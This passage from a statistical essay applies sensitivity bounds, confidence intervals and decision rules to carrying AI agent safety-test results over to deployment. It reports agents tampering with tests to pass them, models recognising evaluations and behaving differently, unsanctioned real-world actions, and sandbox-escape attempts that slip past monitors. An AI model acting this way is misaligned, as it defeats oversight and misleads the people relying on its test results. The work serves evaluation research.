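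A value of λ that is too large leaves the interval correct but uninformative. One sign of this is that the interval depends on outcomes nobody believes in. At λ = 0.20, for example, the bounds allow a failure rate of −6% with the safeguard. Even after the firm cuts this off at zero, the bounds still allow for a safeguard that never fails.

Choosing λ before seeing the results also keeps the results from influencing the choice. An analyst who already knows that the tipping point is 0.08 can find a reason to prefer λ = 0.07, and readers cannot tell whether the reason came first. The same problem arises when choosing between "four times as strong" and "equally strong", or when picking the benchmark covariates. The plan should therefore name the method, the scale, the benchmark covariates and the smallest effect that matters, as well as λ. Boyarsky and colleagues similarly fix the site-level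 variables and their scale in advance.

Much of this can be done early, because the weights and the measured shift depend only on covariates. The firm could have seen how far its task mix was from the mix in deployment before it ran any tests. A value chosen in advance can still be wrong. If the firm had committed to λ = 0.03 and then learned of the 25% failure rate, it should raise the value and report both intervals and the reason for the change.

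## Adding sampling error, reporting the interval and deciding

With Λ capped at 1.2, the firm's bounds on the effect in deployment are −0.243 and −0.082. The firm estimated both from 1,000 runs per arm, so a repeat of the trial would give somewhat different bounds. A confidence interval has to allow for both this sampling error and the gap between trial and deployment.

### Covering the identified set or the true effect

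An analyst can construct an interval to contain, in 95% of repeated trials, either the whole identified set or just the true effect, which is a single value in that set. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed covering just the true effect, which allows a shorter interval.

The firm first needs a standard error for each bound. Its predicted failure rates of 30% without the safeguard and 14% with it have standard errors of 0.0214 and 0.0172. The lower bound is 0.14 ÷ 1.2 − 0.30 × 1.2, so its standard error is

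√( (0.0172 ÷ 1.2)² + (0.0214 × 1.2)² ) = 0.029.

The same calculation gives 0.027 for the upper bound. Both figures assume that the mix of tasks in deployment is known, but they would hardly change if the firm had estimated it from a sample of 2,000 deployment tasks.

An interval meant to cover the whole set can fall short at either end, so the firm allows a 2.5% chance of error at each. It extends the interval 1.96 standard errors beyond each bound, which gives −0.30 to −0.03.

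The true effect, however, can be close to only one of the bounds if they are far apart. Suppose it is −0.082, the upper bound. The interval then fails if its upper end is too low. For its lower end to be too high, the estimate of the lower bound would have to be off by at least 0.16, or more than five standard errors, which practically never happens. The firm can therefore allow the full 5% at each end and use 1.645 standard errors:

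−0.243 − 1.645 × 0.029 = −0.29 and −0.082 + 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.04.

This shortcut fails when the identified set is narrow. At Λ = 1.01 the set is only 0.009 wide, so the interval can miss the true effect on either side, and it contains the effect little more than 90% of the time. It is also narrower than the ordinary 95% interval at Λ = 1 (0.099 against 0.108), even though it rests on a weaker assumption. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes such intervals as valid only pointwise. For any given width of the set, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but no single sample size brings coverage close to 95% for every width.

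Imbens and Manski's solution is to use a multiplier c that solves

Φ(c + width ÷ larger standard error) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The multiplier is 1.96 when the width is zero and falls towards 1.645 as the set widens. For the firm it is about 1.74 at Λ = 1.02 and 1.645 at Λ = 1.2.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the proof relied on an unnoticed assumption that the width is estimated far more accurately than usual when the true width is close to zero. In practice, this holds only if the estimated upper bound can never fall below the estimated lower bound. The firm's bounds meet this condition. At Λ = 1.2, their width is (Λ − 1/Λ) times the sum of the two failure rates, so the error in the width shrinks along with the width. Bounds estimated from separate sources usually don't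 meet the condition, because they can cross.

### Bootstrapping the bounds

Many bounds have no simple formula for their standard errors. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, avoid the need for one. They wrote for missing data and observational studies, but the procedure carries over to the firm's trial:

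1. Draw 1,000 runs from each arm's records, with replacement.
2. Recompute the weights, then find the lowest and highest effects that the cap allows in this new sample.
3. Repeat many times, for example 1,000.
4. Report the 2.5th percentile of the lowest effects and the 97.5th percentile of the highest.

If the analyst knew exactly how the transport assumption failed, an ordinary bootstrap interval for the corrected estimate would be valid. As long as the failure is within the cap, the corrected estimate in every resample lies between the lowest and highest effects the cap allows. The reported interval therefore contains the valid one, whatever the failure is, so it is valid too.

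The interval covers the whole identified set. For the firm, it would again be about −0.30 to −0.03. When the set is wide, an analyst who wants to cover only the true effect, rather than the whole set, can use the 5th and 95th percentiles.

A simpler method is to compute the ordinary 95% interval for the transported estimate and move each end outwards by the largest error allowed. With a strength of at most 0.20 and an imbalance of at most 50 points, the largest error is 0.10, so the firm's interval of −0.21 to −0.11 becomes −0.31 to −0.01. This is valid when the limit is a fixed number. If the analyst estimated the limit, for example from a benchmark covariate, the interval omits the uncertainty in that estimate. The interval can also be too short when the limit is a ratio. At Λ = 2, the upper bound doubles the failure rate with the safeguard, which also doubles that rate's sampling error.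 The standard error of the bound is 0.036, compared with 0.027 for the transported estimate.

All these intervals treat the trial units as random draws from some larger population. Chan gave no standard errors for the bounds on Indiana's schools, partly because nobody knows how those schools came to volunteer. The firm has a similar problem if its engineers picked the test tasks by hand. Its interval then describes what would happen with other tasks picked the same way.

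### Bounds that look too precise

A narrow interval can mean that the assumptions conflict with the data, though it usually suggests good data. Suppose the firm runs separate trials in two test environments, A and B. It assumes that the safeguard works no better in deployment than in A and no worse than in B, so the effect in A is the lower bound and the effect in B is the upper bound. The estimates are −0.13 in A and −0.19 in B, each with a standard error of 0.03.

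The lower bound is now above the upper bound, so no effect satisfies both conditions. Moving each bound outwards by 1.645 standard errors still gives an interval, from −0.18 to −0.14. This interval is 0.04 wide, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary interval from either environment alone. If the estimates had been further apart, there would have been no interval.

In *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2020) calls such results spuriously precise and proposes a remedy. When the two bounds come from separate samples, the analyst computes the interval above and an ordinary 95% interval around a weighted average of the bounds, then reports every value in either interval. For the firm, the average is −0.16 and the combined interval is −0.20 to −0.12. The combined interval can never be empty or very short, but if the firm's assumption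 is false, it is centered on a compromise between A and B that need not be close to the effect in deployment. The firm should also report that the bounds crossed.

The same problem affects methods that search for the extreme effects consistent with several estimated equations, because small estimation errors can rule out values that the true equations allow. In their site-level framework, Boyarsky and colleagues therefore compute standard errors that account for uncertainty in both the equations and the effect. They also combine the data before searching for the extremes, whereas the usual approach searches within separate parts of the data. In simulations with 500 observations, the usual approach failed to produce an interval 89% of the time, while theirs always produced one.

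### A model report

The firm could report its result as follows, with a table of intervals.

> In a trial of 2,000 test runs, the safeguard prevented 12 unauthorized actions per hundred runs. Adjusted to the mix of short and long tasks in deployment, the estimate is 16 (95% confidence interval 11 to 21). This assumes that the safeguard has the same effect in testing and deployment on tasks of the same length. We cannot fully test that assumption, so the table shows how the estimate changes if it is wrong. Λ is the largest factor by which the chance of a failure (an unauthorized action), or of a success, may differ between testing and deployment for tasks of the same length. We prefer Λ = 1.2 because we predicted from the trial a failure rate of 30% without the safeguard, and the rate recorded in deployment is 25%, which is lower by a factor of 1.2. At this value, the safeguard prevents between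 8 and 24 failures per hundred runs, or between 4 and 29 after allowing for sampling error. Based on the trial alone, the safeguard could have no effect if Λ were 1.46, with 20.5% of runs failing with or without it. After allowing for sampling error, we cannot rule out a zero effect once Λ reaches 1.31. Our evidence for 1.2 comes only from runs without the safeguard. If the agent recognizes tests and the safeguard works mainly when it does, Λ could be 3 or more, and our data would not show whether the safeguard helps. The analysis does not cover week-long tasks, later versions of the agent or the safeguard, or differences in how serious the failures are.

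| Λ | Bounds, trial only | 95% interval, trial only | 95% interval, using the recorded 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.11 | −0.14 to −0.08 |
| 1.2 | −0.24 to −0.08 | −0.29 to −0.04 | −0.16 to −0.05 |
| 1.4 | −0.32 to −0.02 | −0.37 to 0.03 | −0.17 to −0.01 |
| 2 | −0.47 to 0.13 | −0.50 to 0.19 | −0.19 to 0.09 |

In the last column, the firm treats the rate without the safeguard as known, so Λ limits only the rate with it. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding assumptions one at a time and showing how each changes the bounds. The last column is separate to show how relying on the deployment record changes them.

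Zhao and colleagues advise reporting the range of estimates alongside the confidence interval. At Λ = 1.2 the trial-only interval is 0.25 wide. The possible gap between trial and deployment accounts for 0.16 of that, so even an unlimited number of test runs would narrow the interval by only 0.09.

A reader could fairly object that 1.2 is the smallest cap consistent with the deployment record. Anyone who prefers Λ = 2 can see from the interval for that cap that the sign of the effect is then uncertain.

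### Deciding when the interval includes zero

The firm still has to decide whether to use the safeguard. Suppose it accepts Λ = 2, so the effect is between −0.47 and 0.13. For simplicity, suppose also that the safeguard costs nothing and sampling error is negligible.

Decision-makers commonly keep the status quo unless a result is statistically significant. Manski objects that this convention ignores the size of the possible losses. If the firm followed it here, it would withhold the safeguard because the interval includes zero. It would then risk 47 avoidable failures per hundred runs rather than risk causing 13.

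The safeguard is better for some effects in the interval and worse for others, so logic alone does not settle the choice. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a strong version of this for data with normally distributed errors. If the data can leave the sign of the effect undetermined, no decision rule is at least as good as another in every possible case and better in some. Even perverse rules, such as adopting a treatment only when its trial went badly, cannot be ruled out this way. The firm therefore needs a further criterion.

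#### The best worst case

The *maximin* rule is to pick the option with the best worst-case outcome. At Λ = 2, the failure rate could be as high as 54% without the safeguard and 28% with it, so following the rule means applying the safeguard to every run.

Suppose the firm learns that the rate without the safeguard is 25%. The worst case with the safeguard is still 28%, so under the rule the firm now withholds the safeguard. It gives up a possible gain of 18 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of 3.

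Montiel Olea and colleagues show that this problem is general. In their setting, a maximin rule keeps the status quo whatever the data, because any rule that sometimes adopts the new policy could adopt it when the data look favorable but the policy does harm.

If a new treatment could be catastrophic, the firm can allow for that by counting a catastrophic failure as equivalent to many ordinary ones. The risk of catastrophe therefore doesn't justify a rule that disregards every outcome except the worst.

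#### The smallest possible regret

*Regret* is the difference between the outcome of a choice and the best outcome the firm could have achieved had it known the true effect. Under *minimax regret*, the firm picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose the firm applies the safeguard to a randomly chosen share s of runs. If the effect is −0.47, the firm should have applied it everywhere, and its regret is 0.47 × (1 − s). If the effect is 0.13, the firm should not have applied it at all, and its regret is 0.13 × s. Raising s reduces one regret and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

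s = 0.47 ÷ (0.47 + 0.13) = 78%.

The largest regret is then about 0.10, compared with 0.13 for applying the safeguard everywhere and 0.47 for never applying it. If the firm cannot split its runs, it would apply the safeguard to all of them under this rule. If the safeguard had a cost equivalent to five failures per hundred runs, the interval would shift to [−0.42, 0.18] and the share of runs given the safeguard would fall to 70%.

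Manski defends splitting as diversification, since it limits the damage from either mistake. Splitting also gives the firm a randomized trial in deployment. The calculation assumes that using the safeguard on some runs does not change what happens in others.

The most common theoretical objection is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the firm knows the rate without the safeguard is 25%, must treat all runs alike, and is considering a second tool with very uncertain results.

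| | Failure rate if the safeguard helps | Failure rate if it backfires | Largest regret without the second tool | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 25% | 25% | 18 points | 20 points |
| Safeguard | 7% | 28% | 3 points | 23 points |
| Second tool | 70% | 5% | – | 63 points |

With only the first two options, the rule chooses the safeguard. When the second tool is added, the rule switches to no safeguard, although it would never choose the tool itself. The statistician Herman Chernoff thought this unreasonable. Manski (2019) replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that a rule should be judged by its effect on welfare, and that breaking Chernoff's condition does not force anyone to pick an option that is worse in every case.

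The problem is also limited, because a new option changes the regrets of the existing options only if it would be the best choice in some possible world. One of the axioms that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses for a version of minimax regret is the weaker requirement that adding an option that is never best should not change how the existing options are ranked.

In practice, the rule may not give a unique answer once sampling error matters. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the identified set is wide enough, infinitely many rules minimize the largest regret, and they can recommend different actions from the same data. All of them sometimes split or randomize treatment, which many organizations cannot do, so the researchers identify the rule that randomizes least. In their main example, when the set is wide enough, that rule randomizes only if the estimated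 bounds include both benefit and harm, and even then not always. By contrast, *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that a decision maker who squares regret, to penalize large losses more, should always split treatment, however narrow the set.

Minimax regret also depends on the chosen cap, so an analyst who uses it still needs a basis for choosing Λ. The firm would apply the safeguard to every run at Λ = 1.2, to 78% of runs at Λ = 2, to 66% at Λ = 3 and to half if it set no cap.

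#### A prior over the possible effects

A firm willing to assign probabilities to the possible effects can choose the option with the best expected outcome. As *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) notes, a firm following this rule treats everyone or no one, depending on the sign of the expected effect. If all values between −0.47 and 0.13 are equally likely, the expected effect is −0.17, so the firm should apply the safeguard to every run.

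Each Λ gives a range of effects, so if the firm puts a prior on Λ, it must also say how likely the values within each range are. It may be easier to put a prior on the error in the transported estimate. The firm should then apply the safeguard unless it expects the true effect to be at least 0.16 above the estimate.

Someone has to choose the prior, and more trial data would not correct a bad one, because the data cannot distinguish between effects inside the identified set. But the decision often doesn't require a precise prior. Even if the only possible effects were −0.47 and 0.13, the firm would have to think the harmful effect, 0.13, was more than 78% likely before withholding the safeguard.

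People who cannot agree on a single prior can agree on a range instead. Manski describes hybrid rules that apply maximin or minimax regret to expected outcomes across such a range. If the firm's engineers put the probability of harm anywhere from 10% to 40%, with the same two possible effects, the expected effect lies between −0.41 and −0.23. Applying the safeguard to all runs is the better choice under every prior in the range, so the engineers don't need to settle their disagreement before deciding.

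## Stating bounds for how AI agents behave in deployment

Developers publish figures for how often their AI agents cheat or exceed their instructions in tests, but customers and regulators mostly care about how the agents behave in deployment. The methods applied to the firm's safeguard also apply to real agents, but many evaluations report a single failure rate with nothing to compare it to, and the agent may react to being tested.

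### Rates and effects

The firm could claim that its agent, with the safeguard on, will take an unauthorized action in 14% of deployment runs, which is a claim about a rate. It could instead claim an effect, that the safeguard will prevent 16 such actions per hundred runs.

A failure rate carries over from the trial to deployment only if every unrecorded cause of failure is equally common in both, or the differences happen to cancel. For the safeguard's effect to carry over, this has to hold only for the causes that change how much the safeguard helps.

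For a given λ, the interval is narrower for the rate (14% ± λ) than for the effect (−0.16 ± 2λ), but a small λ is harder to defend for the rate because many more things have to match.

After release, the firm can check the failure rate by counting failures, but this won't measure the safeguard's effect if every run has the safeguard, because there are no runs without it for comparison. Withholding the safeguard from a small random share of runs would preserve the comparison, if the firm can accept the extra failures.

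Most published safety figures are rates, and some are poor guides to ordinary use. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to the model Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, 95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its general-release models were off. The runs show that the model can behave this way, but the 21% does not estimate how often it would do so for Anthropic's customers.

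### How far forecasts have missed

OpenAI has compared forecasts made before release with what happened afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Automated graders then checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model.

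Over three releases, the forecasts generally fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, a form of *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how work is graded). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

This factor is the smallest Λ that would have covered the error. If OpenAI had capped Λ at 5, which would have been reasonable given the other forecasts, the upper bound would have been 8.5 per 100,000. A *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) might have required fewer than 10 per 100,000. The bound would have met that requirement, but the actual rate was more than three times the limit. On the λ scale, the same error is only 0.03 percentage points, so λ is a poor choice for rare failures. Even λ = 0.01 would allow 1,000 cases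 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues also separated the error caused by changes in what users asked from the error caused by differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the worst errors came mainly from the environment, and adjusting for the mix of conversations would not have removed them.

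The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The data exclude business customers and the coding product Codex, so factors of 2 to 5 may be too optimistic for agents that work for hours with many tools.

### What differs between tests and deployment

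Tools are an obvious difference between testing and deployment, and developers can be wrong about which tools an agent has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. An analyst who adjusted for the recorded tools would have wrongly grouped those runs with runs that had no internet access.

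Task length can change the effect of a safeguard as well as the failure rate. AISI tested whether a monitor that reads only an agent's actions would notice attempts to leave a sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. A trial of long, complicated tasks could therefore overstate how much such a monitor helps on simple ones.

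Users differ in how closely they watch an AI agent's work. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability of a failure from the probability that a failure causes harm. The second probability depends on how much the system does without human involvement. Two customers with the same failure rate can suffer very different harm if only one of them reviews the agent's work.

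In many tests the users are themselves language models. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) acknowledges that an unknown share of its main effect could come from the simulated users. Only one of its four agents showed the effect, because the other three never failed in either arm. Simulated users may still be good enough for ranking agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated customers with 1,000 real conversations and finds that its simulator reproduces the real ranking of agent versions better than a baseline does.

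The model version often differs too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. If the target includes a company's internal use of its models, a trial of the released version leaves out part of the target.

Agents also increasingly work alongside other agents. Cooperative AI's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which bad behavior seems to have spread through a message board. It is unclear how strongly it spread, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The exposed agents may therefore differ from the rest, a problem that also affects the best-known figure from a large experiment on the subject.

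### Does cheating spread between agents?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them sessions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the tests to make the faulty one pass.

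In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each of the other agents saw the previous round's code from six neighbors. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This comparison is not randomized. Vaid chose where to put the planted cheater, but every other cheating neighbor was an agent that had not been planted. Anything that makes a whole neighborhood more or less likely to cheat would produce a gap between the two groups even if no agent influenced another. For example, honest agents in some networks posted warnings, which reduced both cheating and the number of agents with a cheating neighbor.

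The reported counts also imply that the programming problem varied, with eight networks working on one problem and four on another. Nobody cheated in the 3,055 submissions on the second problem, even though those networks also had a planted cheater. If the 44% and 2% figures pool both problems, part of the gap between them reflects the problem and not the neighbors.

The planted cheater also cannot account for the first wave of cheating. At most six of the 191 live agents in a network (about 3%) were next to it, but 11% cheated on the first problem in the first round after the planted cheat. Vaid suspected that seeing honest agents fail might have the same influence as seeing an agent cheat, and in a separate experiment six failing teammates raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

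Other experiments provide better evidence because Vaid wrote the record of teammates' work and changed one feature at a time. Each session started from the same fixed model, and most experiments used every problem equally often in each condition, so these comparisons are about as good as randomized ones. The table uses the same two caps as for the firm.

| Contrast | Set by the experimenter? | Cheating rates | Tipping point, λ | Tipping point, Λ |
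|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating neighbor or none | No | 44% and 2% | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| One accepted cheat in the record or none, GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 96% and 44% | 0.26 | 3.7 |
| Same, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 86% and 9% | 0.385 | 4.3 |
| Same, GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 58% and 17% | 0.205 | 1.8 |
| Honest agents silent or posting warnings | Yes, for whole networks | 30% and 12% | 0.09 | 1.6 |

For the first row, the two rates could be equal in deployment, at 23% if each moved by 21 points or at 9.4% if each changed by a factor of 4.7. If the neighbors caused the whole 42-point gap, exposure to cheating would still raise cheating in any deployment where each rate differs from the experiment's by less than 21 points, or by less than a factor of 4.7.

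But λ and Λ do not limit confounding inside the trial, so no value of either makes 42 points a causal effect. The sampling error is also larger than it would be with thousands of independent agents, because agents in the same network influence each other and there were only 12 networks.

Even the randomized contrasts fail to carry over to some settings within the same study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. For a company that uses that model, the cheating rate in such cases is 0% (or at most about 3.5%, allowing for sampling error) instead of Luna's 96%. That difference far exceeds every tipping point in the table.

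Every task in the study also contained a faulty test. If 2% of a company's tasks contain one and its agents behave like Luna, one accepted cheat would add about one cheat per hundred tasks (0.02 × 0.52) through those tasks. The trial included no tasks like the other 98%, so it doesn't measure the effect on them.

### When the agent recognizes the test

The firm's suspicion that its agent behaves differently in tests was invented, but real models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. Li and colleagues also cite two findings from 2025. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and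 Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the institute's recent pre-release tests. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent fails in 3% of the runs in such a test and that the developer reports only the total. Let a be the failure rate in the 96% of runs where the agent considered that it might be in a test, and b the rate in the other 4%. Then

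0.96 × a + 0.04 × b = 0.03.

If a is zero, b is 75%, and if b is zero, a is about 3.1%. So b, the failure rate in the 4%, could be anything from 0 to 75%. If the thought never occurs to the agent in deployment, the runs in that 4% are the ones that most resemble deployment. A larger test with the same shares would not narrow the range.

| Share of test runs in which the agent considers it might be in a test | Highest possible failure rate in the other runs |
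|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 96% | 75% |
| 97% or more | 100% |

The developer can narrow this range by reporting failures separately for the two groups. In a test of 1,000 runs, 40 would be in the smaller group. If none of the 40 failed, the failure rate in that group would be below about 7% with 95% confidence.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out when testing cannot help. Suppose some condition holds in a share ε of test runs and a share δ of deployment runs, and raises the failure rate by L. If the model's behavior gives no hint of this in any other run, then for the least favorable model, any estimate from m random tests has an expected error of at least

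(δ × L ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

With ε at 4% and 1,000 runs, this limit is practically zero, so the range of 0 to 75% comes from the reporting, not from a limit on what tests can reveal. If only one test run in 10,000 lacked the suspicion, and its absence was constant in deployment and always caused a failure, the expected error would be at least 0.23. This is a failure of overlap, since it would take about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including even one without the suspicion.

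Splitting the runs by whether the agent is suspicious does not show what suspicion causes, because agents may become suspicious mainly in strange or difficult scenarios. It is better to change the cue that might make them suspicious. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the result comes from one environment, chosen because models cheat in it. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the others.

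A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse in it than in deployment. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it believes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Even people with good access can find it hard to settle the direction of the bias. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The two explanations are better training and awareness of the evaluation. Both fit the test results, but only better training implies that behavior in deployment will improve as much.

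### Does stated suspicion measure belief?

The split by recognition relies on what the agent writes, which can overstate or understate how often it recognizes a test. An agent may recognize a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues call stated awareness a lower bound and cite a finding that models without written reasoning mention evaluations in under 1% of cases. In the illustration, if the agent suspected a test in three quarters of the 4% of runs where it didn't mention one, the unsuspecting group would be only 1% of runs, and its failure rate could be anything up to 100%.

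The opposite error is to treat an excuse, or a passing thought that a run might be a test, as a belief that it is one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's cybersecurity incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In such runs, the decision to attack may have caused the stated suspicion, and sorting runs by that suspicion would then misattribute the failures.

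An alternative is to read a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. But a model can represent a difference without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds across 37 open models that detecting a test and changing behavior can diverge considerably, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that nobody has a reliable mapping between what a model represents, says and does.

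Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 takes a step towards linking evaluation awareness to behavior. Reviewers with access to the model's internals scored 43% of audit transcripts as showing awareness that shaped a concrete choice, cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. But cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about the direction or size of the change. A reader therefore has the imbalance in awareness but not the strength of its effect, and cannot compute their product.

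### Why ordinary benchmarks fail here

Task length is a poor benchmark for recognition. Tests and deployment both contain short and long tasks, but recognition may be nearly universal in tests and rare in deployment, so it can be far more imbalanced than any recorded covariate.

Its strength also varies between model versions. If peralice's figures are right, telling the model about the benchmark changed cheating by 4 points in Fable 5.1 and 27 points in Fable 5.2. A developer who had based the cap on the older version would have needed one nearly seven times higher for the newer version. The influence of age on a drug's effect does not change that much from trial to trial.

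Held-out test environments are no better a guide to deployment, since the agent may take all of them for tests. Redesigning the test mix to match deployment does not guarantee that the results will carry over either, because the agent may draw new conclusions from the new test material, whereas changing a trial's recruitment does not change any patient's age.

The firm would do better to reduce the imbalance itself. Williams and colleagues found that models voiced suspicion about as often in their simulated deployments as in real traffic, and far more often in traditional evaluations. If the firm used real customer tasks and cut the imbalance from 50 points to 5, a strength of 0.20 would produce an error of 0.01 instead of 0.10. This assumes that how often models voice suspicion reflects how often they are suspicious.

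### Using deployment records as outcomes

Deployment records are useful only if they count the right thing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, recommends defining in advance the event, the opportunities for it to occur and the domain the claim covers. For the firm, two versions of the agent could rank differently by events per run than by events per hour if one takes on longer tasks.

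Graders make mistakes, and the usual correction divides them out. If a grader catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good runs, the corrected failure rate is

(share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f).

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such corrections may not carry over when error rates vary with the kind of run. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures in tests but 60% in deployment, and wrongly flags 1% of successful runs in both. If it flags 10% of deployment runs, the correction based on tests gives a failure rate of 10.1%, but the true rate is 15.3%. A developer who knows only that the grader catches between 60% and 90% of deployment failures should report 10.1% and 15.3% as bounds on the failure rate.

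Monitors can also become less reliable as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out in AISI's least protected simulated sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tests used a version with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so the rate over all runs is 0.36 × 45%, or about 16%. The comparison with earlier models is also not randomized, because each model's refusals determine which of its attempts count.

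If monitors record failures in 1% of runs and miss at most half of all failures, the true failure rate is between 1% and 2%. A fall in recorded incidents after an upgrade could mean fewer failures or more missed ones, so the developer has to re-estimate the share missed.

### Who uses these bounds, and the case against them

Few evaluations of AI agents state such bounds. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that research on the inner workings of models has mostly not adopted the tools for carrying results between settings. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) argues that many decisions in developing language models are causal questions and answering them will probably require new methods.

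Two papers take closely related approaches. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes Manski's bounds for incident databases, where an unknown share of incidents goes unreported. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) certifies the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing did not reveal. It assumes a cap B on how much more common any input is in deployment than in testing, much like a cap on a density ratio. In a simple case, 3,000 test runs without a failure put the test failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, so with B = 5 the deployment rate is below 0.5%. But the cap has to be known, and it concerns inputs. If real customer systems contain inputs that no test contains, no finite B is large enough.

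Even wide bounds can help guide a release, because the developer can use them to decide which figure to collect next, which isn't possible with the single figure of 3%. An interval of 0 to 75% is useless as a forecast, but 40 suitable runs could lower its upper end to 7%.

A more serious objection is that the developer chooses the cap and also profits from the release. Encouragingly, Williams and colleagues froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts used in their main analysis before inspecting the actual rates, although they had changed the method after the release. A developer who does this for every model builds a public record of how large Λ has been, and a cap of 2 is hard to defend after an error of 21. Outsiders can do some of this forecasting, since the same method gave weaker but still informative forecasts from public chat data.

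That record is less useful for an agent that behaves differently because it recognizes that it is deployed. The next model may distinguish deployment from testing better than the last, so no past value of Λ limits what such an agent will do. Failures found in tests are still informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating them as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. An absence of failures is weaker evidence. If none of AISI's 43 runs had gone wrong, the failure rate in that test could still have been nearly 7%, and with Λ = 5 the rate in deployment could have been 34%.
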